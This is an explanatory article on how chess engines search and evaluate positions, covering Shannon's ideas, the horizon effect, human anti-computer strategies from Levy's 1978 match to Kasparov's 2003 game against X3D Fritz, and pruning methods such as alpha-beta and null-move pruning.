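# How look-ahead search gave chess engines an edge over humans and ended anti-computer play in slow games

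## How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. People have written engines since the 1950s, and for about forty years the best human players beat them. In the 1990s, engines began to beat leading grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) when each side had only a few minutes, but the best players could still match them in games that lasted several hours. They did so partly through anti-computer play, which means choosing moves and positions because engines handle them badly. Usually that meant a slow plan whose benefits would come long after the point where the engine's search stopped. By about 2005, anti-computer play no longer produced wins at the top level. Lai (2015) wrote in *Giraffe*, a thesis about an engine that learned from games against itself, that even the best humans had "no realistic chance" against an engine on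 a smartphone.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, laid out most of the ideas that explain this change before anyone had a working chess program.

### The game tree

In chess, two players, White and Black, take turns on a board of 64 squares. Each tries to checkmate the other, which the Laws of Chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, describe as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. Some games end in a draw, for instance when neither side has enough pieces left for checkmate to be possible. Chess players normally count one turn by each side as a single move, so programmers use the word ply for one turn by one side.

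The possible continuations from any chess position form a game tree. Each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, which has its own branches for the opponent's replies, and so on down to checkmates and draws. Because chess involves no chance or hidden information, anyone who had the whole tree could in principle work backward from the final results to find the best move at every point. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that every position must therefore be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. He imagined that two players of unlimited intellect would look over the pieces and end the game before making a move, either by one resigning or by agreeing to a draw.

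A computer can search every line of play in noughts and crosses, since there are at most 362,880. Lai estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves in an average position and about 80 plies in an average game, which makes a tree of around 10^123 lines. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves and got 10^120. He calculated that a machine handling one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A computer a trillion times faster would still need more than 10^78 years. Nor could a machine store the right move for every position, since there are roughly 10^43 positions.

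The number of positions grows quickly as an engine looks further ahead. With 35 moves per position, there are 35 positions after one ply, 1,225 after two, about 1.5 million after four, and about 1.8 billion after six. An engine therefore has to stop after a certain number of plies, called its search depth.

### Scoring a position without looking further

The search usually stops before the game has ended, so there is no result to work backward from. The engine instead uses an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a numerical score without looking any further ahead. By the usual convention, a positive score favours White and a negative one favours Black.

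Shannon based a simple example formula on what chess players already believed. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, enough to outweigh everything else on the board. The formula subtracts half a point for each pawn with one of three structural weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for every legal move available, on the theory that the side with more freedom usually stands better. The score is White's total minus Black's.

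Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black. The knight adds 3, the weak pawns subtract 1 and the cramped position subtracts another 1, which leaves White ahead by 1, or about a pawn. Shannon offered these weights as rough guesses and expected experiments to improve them. He warned that almost any chess principle has counterexamples, so such a formula is right only on average.

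### Minimax on a small tree

The engine uses the scores in the tree to choose a move by minimax, a method that John von Neumann developed in 1928 and Shannon adapted to chess. White wants the score to be high and Black wants it low. The engine therefore assumes that Black will answer each White move with the reply that gives the lowest score, so White should choose the move for which that lowest score is highest.

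In this tree, White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. Material is level at the start, and a black pawn guards the rook that White could take.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | Pawn takes queen | −4 |
| Queen takes rook | Some other move | +5 |
| Knight comes into play | Black brings out a piece | +0.2 |
| Knight comes into play | Black blocks in a bishop | +0.6 |

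The first pair of scores comes from counting material. If Black recaptures, White has won a rook (5) and lost a queen (9), which gives −4. If Black plays something else, White is a rook ahead. The scores in the second pair differ only by a few legal moves.

Black moves second, so the engine takes the minimum within each pair. Queen takes rook is worth −4 because Black will recapture, and the knight move is worth +0.2. The engine then takes the maximum, +0.2, and plays the knight move. The +5 is the highest score in the table, but it doesn't affect the choice because White can get it only if Black blunders. Lai notes that nearly all engines make this cautious assumption that the opponent plays as well as they do.

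If the engine in the same example searched only one ply, it would score the position right after the queen takes the rook, find +5, and lose its queen. Searching a second ply prevents that mistake, but a search that stops at two plies, or even ten, will still miss decisive events just past that depth in other lines. Programmers call this kind of error the horizon effect.

Deeper searches repeat the procedure. At four plies, the engine takes the minimum over Black's last replies, then the maximum over White's second moves, then the minimum over Black's first replies, and finally the maximum over the moves it could play now.

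### Shannon's two strategies

No machine can search the whole tree, so a programmer has to decide which part to search. Shannon described two ways to choose, and chess programmers still use his names for them.

A type A strategy examines every legal move, every reply and so on, down to a fixed depth. Shannon thought it would be slow and weak. Searching three full moves ahead meant examining about a billion positions. At one microsecond each, which was very optimistic for 1950, that came to more than 16 minutes per move, or ten hours for the machine's half of a 40-move game. The search would also stop at its fixed depth even in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when a material count is most misleading.

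A type B strategy searches only selected moves and follows the forcing ones further. Shannon's version needed two extra rules. The first tests whether a position has settled, with no piece under immediate threat of capture. The search goes at least two moves deep and continues until the position passes this test, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The second rule decides which moves are worth searching. It rates checks, captures and attacks above quiet moves, and the standard a move must meet rises as the search gets deeper. Shannon insisted that this rule must not drop moves just because they look bad at first, since leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is sometimes the strongest move.

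Shannon preferred type B, which is closer to how people play. Early programmers tried both. According to lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), Alan Turing's 1951 program followed up only captures, and it lost to a weak player when Turing simulated it by hand. A type A program on the MANIAC-1 computer at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to search four plies of a simplified game on a 6×6 board. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur.

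Type B programs sometimes discarded the move that mattered before searching it, and nobody found a filtering rule reliable enough to prevent this. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type A programs overtook them in the 1970s, thanks to sufficient computing power and better search algorithms. One of those algorithms was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax result. Most engines since then have stayed closer to type A, with some type B selectivity added back.

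### Tactics and long-term plans

A search of this sort is very good at tactics, which are forced sequences that lead to a gain within a few moves, but poor at some other parts of chess. In a typical fork, White's knight attacks the black king and queen at once. Black has to deal with the attack on the king, and the knight then takes the queen. This takes three plies, so a type A engine with a search depth of three cannot miss it, and it has to look at only about 43,000 positions to find it. Shannon predicted that a machine would play "brilliantly" up to its limits, giving up a queen if the resulting gain fell within reach of its calculation.

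Long-term plans take many moves to produce a result, and the moves in between are not forced. For example, White may leave Black with an isolated pawn, one with no black pawn on either neighbouring file to defend it. Black's pieces then have to guard it while White brings up attackers one at a time, and the pawn may fall twenty moves later. In a slow attack, White might spend ten moves shifting pawns and pieces toward the black king before making a threat. A player can also exchange pieces steadily because the endgame, the last phase with few pieces left, will be favourable, even though the current position looks level.

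A complete search 20 full moves (40 plies) deep would cover about 10^62 lines, so the engine can take account of an isolated pawn only through the evaluation function. Shannon recognized this and recommended that the function concentrate on effects likely to outlast the search and leave tactics to the search itself. The half-point penalty for a weak pawn therefore stands in for everything that might happen to the pawn later. The difficulty is that the penalty is the same whether the pawn is harmless or will lose the game.

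Grandmasters do better here, but mostly not by calculating further. Shannon quoted the American master Reuben Fine, who dismissed the idea that masters foresee everything as "pure fantasy" and advised noting the main consequences for two moves while working out forced lines as they come up. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had masters talk aloud while they chose a move. In the example that Shannon reproduced, a master considered 44 positions in sixteen lines, the longest four and a half moves deep. A world champion might calculate 15 or 20 moves ahead, but only along a handful of lines. According to Lai, the world champion Garry Kasparov can't have examined more than 3 to 5 positions a second in his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million.

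People had a sense of where a position was heading. A strong player can judge that an isolated pawn will be a burden for the rest of the game, and choose moves accordingly, without working out a particular sequence in which it is captured.

### Ratings and clocks

To say how much stronger one player is than another, chess uses Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

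expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The official conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) follows a slightly different curve, but it too gives 0.76 at 200 points, and at 400 points it gives 0.92 where the formula gives 0.91.

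Ratings are comparable only within the group of players whose games produced them. Some organisations rate engines only on games against other engines, so the formula does not apply to the difference between a grandmaster's FIDE rating and an engine's rating on one of those lists.

A slow game, which chess players call classical or standard, gives each side about two hours or more. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player, assuming a game of 60 moves, whenever either player is rated 2400 or higher. FIDE's (2023) regulations for fast chess give each player more than 10 but less than 60 minutes in a rapid game, and more than 3 but at most 10 minutes in a blitz game. Many events add a few seconds after every move, and FIDE counts these as if the game lasted 60 moves, so a control of 60+30 (60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) counts as 90 minutes.

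FIDE now plans to make 60+30 a standard classical time control that needs no special approval, as ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reported in October. The matches between grandmasters and engines were played under the older, slower controls, so "slow" here keeps its two-hour meaning.

Engines that looked only a few moves ahead came to beat people who planned much further ahead, even in slow games. This is puzzling because human planning should have counted most in those games.

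## How people exploited the limits of engine search

An engine that searches a certain number of plies ahead and then scores the resulting positions makes predictable mistakes, and from the 1970s strong players learned to exploit them. Some of their methods won games against the best engines in the world, but others did more harm to the players than to the engines.

### The horizon effect

Suppose an engine searches 10 plies ahead and its opponent begins a plan that will win a pawn on ply 18. In every line the engine examines, the pawn is still on the board when the search stops. The evaluation function gives almost the same score to moves that would stop the plan and moves that ignore it, so the engine chooses between them on small differences, such as a bishop having one more available square. The engine finds the loss of the pawn only after four moves by each side, when it is 10 plies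 away.

When the engine first sees the threat to the pawn, it has five moves left to defend it. If one or two are enough, the plan fails. But if the defence takes seven, the engine needed to start before its search could detect the threat. Anti-computer plans therefore worked best when the gain lay beyond the engine's search depth and the defence took more moves than the engine had left once it saw the threat.

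Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, named the horizon effect. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced it to how the evaluation function interacts with the rule for ending the search. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, a doctoral thesis that expanded the paper, pointed out that a program misses anything its evaluation function cannot detect at the last ply. The best programs of the time searched about 5 plies. Berliner thought that a master had to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, and that a program unable to look 10 plies ahead would be exposed to any 10-ply threat.

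The horizon can also make an engine use up an advantage too early. In one of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to the far end of the board, where it would become a queen. An engine searching three plies ahead pushes the pawn immediately, because Black then has to give up a knight to stop it. Two quiet bishop moves first would have forced the pawn through to become a queen without allowing that trade, but the queen would have appeared beyond the three plies the engine searched.

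### Giving up material to hide a loss

In Berliner's best-known example, an engine gives up pieces to delay a loss beyond its search depth. A black pawn attacks White's bishop at the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat, but Black can then trap it by pushing another pawn. White's engine searches three plies and then follows only captures until none are left.

1. The engine tries the retreat. Black pushes the pawn, White makes some other move, and the captures that follow show that the bishop is lost.
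2. The engine tries pushing a central pawn to attack a black knight. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. The three plies are used up. Black's trapping move isn't a capture, so the search never looks at it, and the engine concludes that it has saved a bishop for the price of a pawn.
3. On the next turn the threat is still there. The engine now gives a rook for a bishop, because this again leaves the retreat as the last ply.

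By Shannon's piece values, White has lost 1 point for the pawn and 2 for trading a rook for a bishop. That equals the 3 points the threatened bishop was worth, and Black can still trap that bishop. Berliner had watched programs give up material this way for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Some programmers had their engines search the best line two plies deeper before trusting it. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out, but not those that took two or more, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon would not solve the problem. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the problem an unresolved defect, in a passage quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki.

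Players could provoke this behaviour. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 article, describes an ending in which a black knight was trapped in the corner beside White's king. Taking the knight would have lost the game, because Black's king would have had time to help its pawns advance. Friedel moved the king away instead. The chess computer calculated that the king could return and take the knight, and gave up two pawns, one after the other, to delay the capture. Without those pawns, the game was a draw. In another ending, programs of that period failed to win from a winning position, but a modern engine running in a web browser won easily with a thousandth of a second per move.

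### David Levy's waiting method

David Levy, a Scottish International Master (one rank below grandmaster), was the first person to exploit these weaknesses systematically. In 1968 he bet £1,250 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet ended with a match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, as Byte's *Life with Your Computer* (1978) reports. Levy needed three points from the six scheduled games.

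Levy aimed to play closed, quiet games until a weakness appeared in the program's position, then attack it. In game 1 he played almost all of his first twelve moves on the three rows nearest him, including one that returned a knight to the back row. But Chess 4.7 had put a knight on an advanced square for no particular reason, and while Levy thought for more than eight minutes about how to drive it away, the program kept searching and found a knight sacrifice that won material. Levy later said that he would have resigned against a human master. He played on because he expected to outmanoeuvre the program in the endgame, and he got a draw.

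Levy won games 2 and 3 with quiet play and apparently little effort, and needed only a draw in game 4. A few hours before that game, he played a local speed-chess expert, Josef Smolij, who specialised in a reckless pawn sacrifice he called the Smash-Crash Gambit. Levy decided to try it against the computer. Chess 4.7 kept the extra pawn, neutralised the attack and won in 56 moves, the first time a computer had beaten a master under tournament conditions. Smolij complained that the gambit was meant for use against people, not machines. Levy returned to closed play in game 5 and won both the game and the bet.

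The same player faced the same program within ten days, so this is close to a controlled comparison, though a small one. The player won three closed games, drew another, and lost the open one.

Donald Michie, one of the computer scientists whose predictions had provoked the bet, later described the method. According to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989), Levy called it "do nothing — but do it very well." Michie thought it would not work against human masters, who would use the free time to build up an attack. A program, though, would sooner or later drift into a strategically lost position without its score showing this. He also recognized the main danger, that a stronger player with less experience of computers would get impatient and try tactics.

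Michie reported a test of the method on Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, which examined over 700,000 positions a second. Dominic Lawson, a former county player rated around 2250, played a 30-minute game against it after about an hour's briefing from Levy. He got the program into serious trouble but then ran short of time and lost. Levy played Deep Thought in December 1989 and lost all four games.

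### What worked and what did not

Levy's closed positions remained the core of anti-computer play because they made deeper search less useful. When locked pawns keep the pieces apart, there are few captures or checks to calculate, and searching one ply deeper mostly leads to the same position with one piece on a different square. Matt Bengtson's *Weaknesses of Chess Computers*, a strong player's collection of games from 1997 and 1998, recommends blocked pawn structures for this reason, especially the King's Indian, where the central pawns often lock.

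One of Bengtson's games shows how little some engines could do in such positions. He set up his pawns and pieces on his first three rows, a scheme he credits to a Dutch amateur named Engelkes, and then moved his rook back and forth. His opponent, a version of the engine Crafty, moved its queen, rooks and king around for 49 moves without touching a pawn. It then pushed one just before either player could have claimed a draw for 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The game was still drawn, after 175 moves. Bengtson thought the top programs were already too strong for this, and programmers were by then choosing their engines' opening moves to avoid blocked positions.

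Game statistics only partly support the advice to lock the pawns against engines. Sonas (2003), in *How (not) to play chess against computers*, looked at five years of games between people and computers. Engines did badly in the King's Indian and the Sicilian, which have a reputation for tactics, and unusually well in the French and the Ruy Lopez, which players consider more strategic. Locked pawns could explain the King's Indian result but not the Sicilian one, since Sicilian games tend to be open. Sonas acknowledged that there might be too few games to establish the true pattern.

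A slow attack on the king exploited both the engine's limited search depth and an error in its evaluation. Players usually castle early, which puts the king behind a row of pawns. Bengtson could win with what he called "stock" methods, such as a bishop sacrifice beside the castled king that gained its advantage too many moves later for the engine to calculate. Lautier (2004) writes in *Lautier on Man vs Machine* that all engines of the time also treated advancing the pawns in front of one's own king as a serious weakness. That is usually right, but when the centre is closed the opponent can't get at the exposed king, and the pawns can be used to attack. Kasparov used this in the second game of his 2003 match against the engine X3D Fritz and reached a very promising position, but on move 32 he overlooked a simple tactic that cost him a rook, and he lost. Good anti-computer players often lost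 promising positions this way, since they had to play for several hours without a blunder for a good plan to succeed.

Players created long-term pawn weaknesses to exploit the evaluation function's fixed penalty for a weak pawn. In the last game of the 1996 match, Kasparov advanced his pawns on one side of the board until Deep Blue's queen, both rooks and a bishop were packed around one corner behind them. Deep Blue had lost hardly any material when its operators resigned.

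The advice to avoid exchanges was meant to keep the engine's search shallow. Without pruning, a search of a billion positions reaches about 5.8 plies if each position has 35 legal moves, and about 7.7 if each has 15, which is more typical once most of the pieces are gone. But early engines also evaluated endgames badly, which was a reason to exchange pieces, and Levy went into an endgame on purpose in 1978. The advice became sounder as engines got faster.

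Sacrificing material to exploit an engine's tendency to take it had a mixed record. Bengtson describes engines that took pawns most people would have been afraid to take and then held on to the extra material. In a 1998 blitz game, an engine took a pawn he had offered and came out ahead on material, but 14 moves later one of its bishops was still on its starting square, and it lost. Bengtson thought a player can't plan for this and has to wait for it to happen.

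Sacrificing for an attack, as grandmasters do against each other, went much worse. Sonas measured how often 30 players won games against similarly rated people after giving up material. The average for grandmasters was around 10 or 11 percent. Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin, at 7 to 9 percent, had done considerably better against computers than their ratings predicted. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov had rates at least twice as high as those three, and had played at least 200 points below expectation against computers. The figures are consistent with what Levy found in game 4, but they don't prove that sacrifices lost the games, because Sonas measured the players' style against people and not what they sacrificed against engines.

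Short-term traps almost never worked, because an engine finds any trap that falls within its search depth. Trying to out-calculate an engine in an open position worked no better. Keene gives the example of Ildikó Mádl, a member of Hungary's Olympic gold-medal team, who chose a sharp Sicilian against a commercial chess computer in a 1988 speed tournament and lost in 33 moves.

Players also tried strange openings. An engine begins the game from an opening book, a store of prepared moves, and an odd early move forces it to rely on search in a position with no tactics to calculate. In game 3 of the 1997 rematch, Kasparov opened by moving his queen's pawn one square, which grandmasters rarely do, and he chose quiet set-ups in his other games with White.

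Kasparov's anti-computer play against Deep Blue in 1997 backfired, though not mainly in his games with White, where he scored a win and two draws. In 1996, playing more normally, he had scored two wins and a draw with White. His odd openings in 1997 took Deep Blue out of its preparation, but they also kept him from using his own, which was the best in the world. He later wrote that by playing anti-computer chess he had also been playing anti-Kasparov chess.

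Kasparov lost the match to Deep Blue in game 6, where he had Black and allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue's opening moves, said the team had told the machine that morning to make the sacrifice without consulting its database (Cape Argus, 2024). When its stored moves ran out three moves later, Deep Blue was behind on material but rated its position as better by a pawn. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move.

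### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, game 3

The clearest published example of a plan that an engine could not find comes from game 3 of Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz in November 2003. Kasparov, still the highest-rated player in the world, had lost game 2 and had White in this one. X3D Fritz, a version of a German commercial program, examined about four million positions a second.

Players name squares by a letter for the column, or file (a to h from White's left), and a number for the row (1 to 8 from White's side). After White's 12th move neither side had captured anything, and the pawns stood like this:

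| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | a2 | b6 | c5 | d4 | e3 | f2 | g2 | h2 |
| Black | a5 | b7 | c6 | d5 | e4 | f7 | g7 | h7 |

The pawns on the b, c, d and e files blocked each other. Black's pawn on a5 was weak because no other black pawn could defend it. Short (2003), in *The Sunday chess column*, describes White's plan as it stood a move later, which was to bring a knight to b3, take the a5 pawn and then advance White's own a-pawn. At a6 that pawn would attack b7, the base of Black's pawn chain. Short, a grandmaster who had challenged Kasparov for the world title, thought the plan was very slow and that Black had no direct defence against it.

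Black could, however, attack on the other side by pushing the f-pawn to f5 and then f4, where it would hit e3, the base of White's chain. The Washington Times (2003) compares the game with one from 1948, in which the Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres, playing Black against Samuel Reshevsky, reached the same position after White's 11th move. Keres began pushing a pawn on that side on his 12th move, lost the a-file pawn's protection for good, and won on move 63 through lines that his attack had opened. The position was therefore playable for someone who understood what it required.

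Fritz castled and then put a bishop on d6, where a white pawn could take it. This was a trap, since taking the bishop would have let a black knight win White's queen. Kasparov guarded his b6 pawn instead, and Fritz moved the bishop back to e7. Kasparov then took the pawn on a5 with his knight. In his notes to the game, the German grandmaster Karsten Müller was surprised that the program did not now rate its position as much worse (Mueller, 2003).

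For the next 25 moves Fritz moved its pieces back and forth. Its queen went to d7, e6, h6, g6, then back to e6 and d7. A bishop left its starting square on move 23 and was back there on move 37. The king moved into the corner, out of it, and in again. Short called several of these moves "senseless". Fritz never moved its f-, g- or h-pawn.

Meanwhile Kasparov spent three moves walking his king to b2, behind his own pawns, which would have been far too slow in an open position. He then pushed the a-pawn to a6. Fritz took it and levelled the material, so Black's piece count improved just as its position was falling apart. Kasparov attacked Black's weak pawns at a6 and c6, and Fritz couldn't hold both. On move 43 a knight took the pawn on a6. White now had a passed pawn on b6, which no black pawn could stop from advancing to become a queen.

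The table gives the number of plies Fritz would have had to look ahead from two points at which Black could still have started the counterattack. The last row comes from a continuation that ChessBase, Fritz's maker, published after the game.

| Event | White's move | Plies from move 13 | Plies from move 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes the pawn on a5 | 16 | 6 | already played |
| Pawn reaches a6 | 29 | 32 | 16 |
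| Knight takes the pawn on a6 | 43 | 60 | 44 |
| Nothing can stop the b-pawn | 53 | 80 | 64 |

Kasparov was in no hurry, and a more direct version of the plan might have taken eight or ten fewer plies, but that would still have been far beyond Fritz's reach. Dawn's *Kasparov outwits computer* (2003) reports that the game lasted more than four hours, or roughly three minutes per move. At that rate Fritz examined about 700 million positions per move, enough for about 6 plies without pruning and 11 or 12 with ideal pruning. Like other engines, it skipped many unpromising moves to search deeper, so it probably reached a depth in the teens.

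The problem came from Fritz's evaluation function as well as its search depth. Lautier thought that any human player would have pushed the f-pawn on move 21, and that if White then used the g-pawn to keep it from reaching f4, Black could push its own g-pawn and renew the threat. The evaluation function immediately penalized such moves for weakening Fritz's castled king, while the benefit of the counterattack lay many plies away. Müller wondered whether the programmers had forbidden the advance altogether.

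People could see the plan. Short thought that an ordinary club player would have found Black's counterattack, and Lautier wrote that a child could have won White's side of the game. Lautier was exaggerating, but there was very little to calculate. Fritz's programmers resigned for it on move 45, when its evaluation was only about a pawn and a half in White's favour.

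## How engines came to look further ahead, and what each extra step was worth

Against Kasparov, X3D Fritz probably searched more than twice as many plies ahead as it could have by looking at every line. It could do this because programmers had worked since the 1950s on ways to skip lines or cut them short. Some of these methods never change which move the engine picks. Others risk missing a better move, and although they usually work, they tend to fail in the slow positions that Levy and Kasparov steered for.

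### Alpha-beta pruning

The small tree in which White can take a rook with the queen or bring a knight into play shows how alpha-beta pruning works. Suppose the engine looks at the knight move first. Black's two replies score +0.2 and +0.6, so the move is worth +0.2. The engine then looks at the queen capture and finds that Black's pawn can take the queen, which scores −4. It can stop there, because the capture is now worth at most −4 and White already has a move worth +0.2. Black's other reply scores +5, but Black doesn't have to play it. The engine scores three positions instead of four and still chooses the knight move. In a real game Black would have about 35 replies, and the engine would skip 34 of them.

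The same reasoning works for Black. Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986) gives an example three plies deep. One reply by Black holds White to a score of 5. The engine then tries a different reply, and the first White answer it looks at scores 6. Black will avoid that reply whatever White's remaining answers are worth, so the engine skips them. The method is named after two numbers the engine keeps throughout the search. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The engine drops a line once it turns out to be worth no more than alpha, or at least as much as beta.

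The saving depends on the order in which the engine looks at moves. If it had started with the queen capture, it would have found a value of −4. Both replies to the knight move are better for White than −4, so the engine would have had to score all four positions and would have saved nothing.

In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how much the method can save. If every position has b legal moves, the search is d plies deep and the engine always looks at the best move first, it has to score

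b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions instead of b^d. The brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in one term and down in the other. The formula follows from the two things the engine has to establish. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must check every reply by Black, so the number of lines multiplies by b on Black's turns only. To show that Black can hold White to that score, it needs every White move and one good reply to each, so the number multiplies on White's turns only. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs to both sets, so the formula subtracts 1. In the small tree b and d are both 2, and 2 + 2 − 1 gives the three positions that the engine scored.

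The table uses 35 moves per position and a speed of 200 million positions a second, which Deep Blue reached in quiet positions.

| Search depth | Positions, every line | Positions, best case | Time, every line | Time, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plies | 2.3 × 10^12 | 3 million | 3 hours | 0.015 seconds |
| 10 plies | 2.8 × 10^15 | 105 million | 160 days | half a second |
| 12 plies | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion | 535 years | 18 seconds |
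| 14 plies | 4.1 × 10^21 | 129 billion | 656,000 years | 11 minutes |

With ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 on average (the square root of 35) instead of 35, so a computer that could search six plies in a given time without pruning can search about twelve.

### Putting the best move first

An engine can't know the best move before it searches, so it guesses which moves to try first. Captures are a good guess, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because the reply that refutes a bad move is often a capture. Many engines also remember a couple of "killer" moves at each level of the tree. These are moves that recently let the engine skip the rest of a position's moves. A bishop move that refuted one line may well refute the line next to it. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on both chess and checkers, generalised this by keeping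 a count for every pair of starting and destination squares, wherever in the tree the move occurs.

The engine gets its best guesses from iterative deepening. It searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies, then three, and so on until its time runs out, so it always has a move ready. Each search begins with the best line from the previous one. The repetition adds little work because the earlier searches are small compared with the last, and the better ordering saves time in the later ones. Early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than going straight to the final depth. Marsland measured an average overhead of only 5 percent, even without stored results.

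Good move ordering saves work in another way. Once the engine has a score for the move it ranked first, it only has to test whether each remaining move beats that score, which takes less work than finding the move's exact value. If a move beats it, the engine has to search that move again in full.

Poor move ordering slows the engine but doesn't change the score alpha-beta returns. In a typical case Marsland describes, a good move scores poorly in the first few short searches and drops to the bottom of the list. Many plies later it turns out to be the best, but the engine has had to search every move above it first, which can take a very long time. Even so, by 2001 most strong game-playing programs were searching within a small constant factor of alpha-beta's best case.

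### Storing positions

Different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, White can bring out a knight and then a bishop, or the bishop first. An engine without a memory would search everything that follows twice, so engines keep a large table of positions they have already searched, called a transposition table.

Marsland explains the usual way to look up positions, which Albert Zobrist proposed in 1970. The engine assigns a random number to each of the 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour) on each of the 64 squares, then combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a single index. When a piece moves, the engine only has to replace one number with another, so finding the right place in the table takes almost no time. Each entry holds the best move found, the score, whether that score is exact or only a limit, and how deep the engine searched from that position.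 If that search was deep enough, the engine uses the stored score instead of searching again. Otherwise, it searches again and tries the stored move first.

The table can run out of room. In Marsland's tests, a table with 8,000 entries was overloaded at a depth of six plies, because new entries kept replacing ones the engine still needed. Two different positions can also be assigned the same place in the table, so each entry includes a check number to tell them apart.

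### Following captures and forced moves

Shannon had already seen that a search shouldn't stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Engines handle this with a quiescence search, a small extra search at the end of each line. It looks only at captures and sometimes at checks or pawns about to become queens. The side to move may decline to capture and accept the current score, since it doesn't have to make a losing capture. When no worthwhile capture is left, the evaluation function scores the position.

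Marsland wrote in 1986 that nobody had a theory of which moves belong in this search, and that the versions then in use handled forks and threats of checkmate badly. In his example, Black is bound to lose the queen to an attack that uses a bishop on the long diagonal. Black can put four pawns in the bishop's way, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. An eight-ply search ends at that point with the queen still on the board, and an engine that then follows only captures may score the line as losing four pawns instead of the queen.

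An extension lengthens a line that contains forcing moves. The simplest kind adds a ply whenever a player gives check. One engine programmer, in a post on the Chess Programming Wiki, says the purpose is to expose the horizon effect, not to find distant checkmates as is commonly believed. When each check adds a ply, a few pointless checks no longer hide a loss from the engine.

Deep Blue's designers made much heavier use of extensions. As Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, explain, their preference for uneven searching went back to a correspondence match that their earlier machine, Deep Thought, lost to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked significantly further ahead. Their method dealt in pairs of moves, a forcing move and the reply it forces. Ideally the engine would add two plies for every such pair, but then the search practically never ends. They used a system of credit instead:

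1. When a player has only one good move, or two or three, the engine gives that side some credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply. A single good move earns more than a choice of three, and a move that is the only legal one can earn two full plies.
2. Nothing happens until a side has built up more than two plies of credit. An isolated check is easy enough to search through, while a series of them is where people out-calculate machines.
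3. The engine then makes the line longer. A credit of 2.5 buys one extra ply and 3.25 buys two.
4. Each side has its own account, and when one side spends credit the other loses the same amount. Otherwise a line in which both sides play their best moves would keep growing.

Extending the search along forcing lines typically reduced Deep Blue's ordinary depth by two plies, which its designers thought worthwhile. Such extensions help with sacrifices and attacks on the king, but they do little against a slow plan, because it contains hardly any forcing moves. Kasparov's march to take the a5 pawn and push his own a-pawn would have earned almost no credit toward an extension.

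### Spending less on moves that look bad

Null-move pruning works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. Suppose White is a rook ahead in some line. The engine lets White pass, which the rules don't allow, so Black gets two moves in a row. If Black still can't bring the score below beta, the line is almost certainly too good for White, and Black would have avoided it earlier. The engine then drops the line without searching any of White's real moves. The test is quick because the engine searches less deeply after the pass, often by three plies. If each ply multiplies the work by six, searching three fewer plies makes the search about 200 times smaller.

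The test gives the wrong answer in zugzwang, a position where every move makes things worse and a player would rather pass. Zugzwang is rare with many pieces on the board and common in endings with only kings and pawns, so engines usually switch the method off in those endings. A subtler problem is that the shortened search can miss a slow threat. If Black has a threat that takes 15 plies to carry out, a short search after White's pass will not find it, and the engine will drop the line without having seen the threat.

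Deep Blue's designers decided against null-move pruning because they wanted a guarantee that the machine had searched every line to some minimum depth, and they did not think the early research justified giving that up. They used null moves, in which a side passes its turn, only to detect threats. If a side that passes soon loses something, the opponent must have been threatening it, and the engine may give the line credit toward a deeper search.

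Late-move reductions rely on the engine sorting its moves well enough that the best one is usually among the first few. The engine searches the later moves a ply or more less deeply, and if one does better than expected, it searches that move again at full depth. The programmer on the Chess Programming Wiki took off one ply and planned to take off more for moves that look ugly, such as putting a knight in the corner when the king is on the other side of the board.

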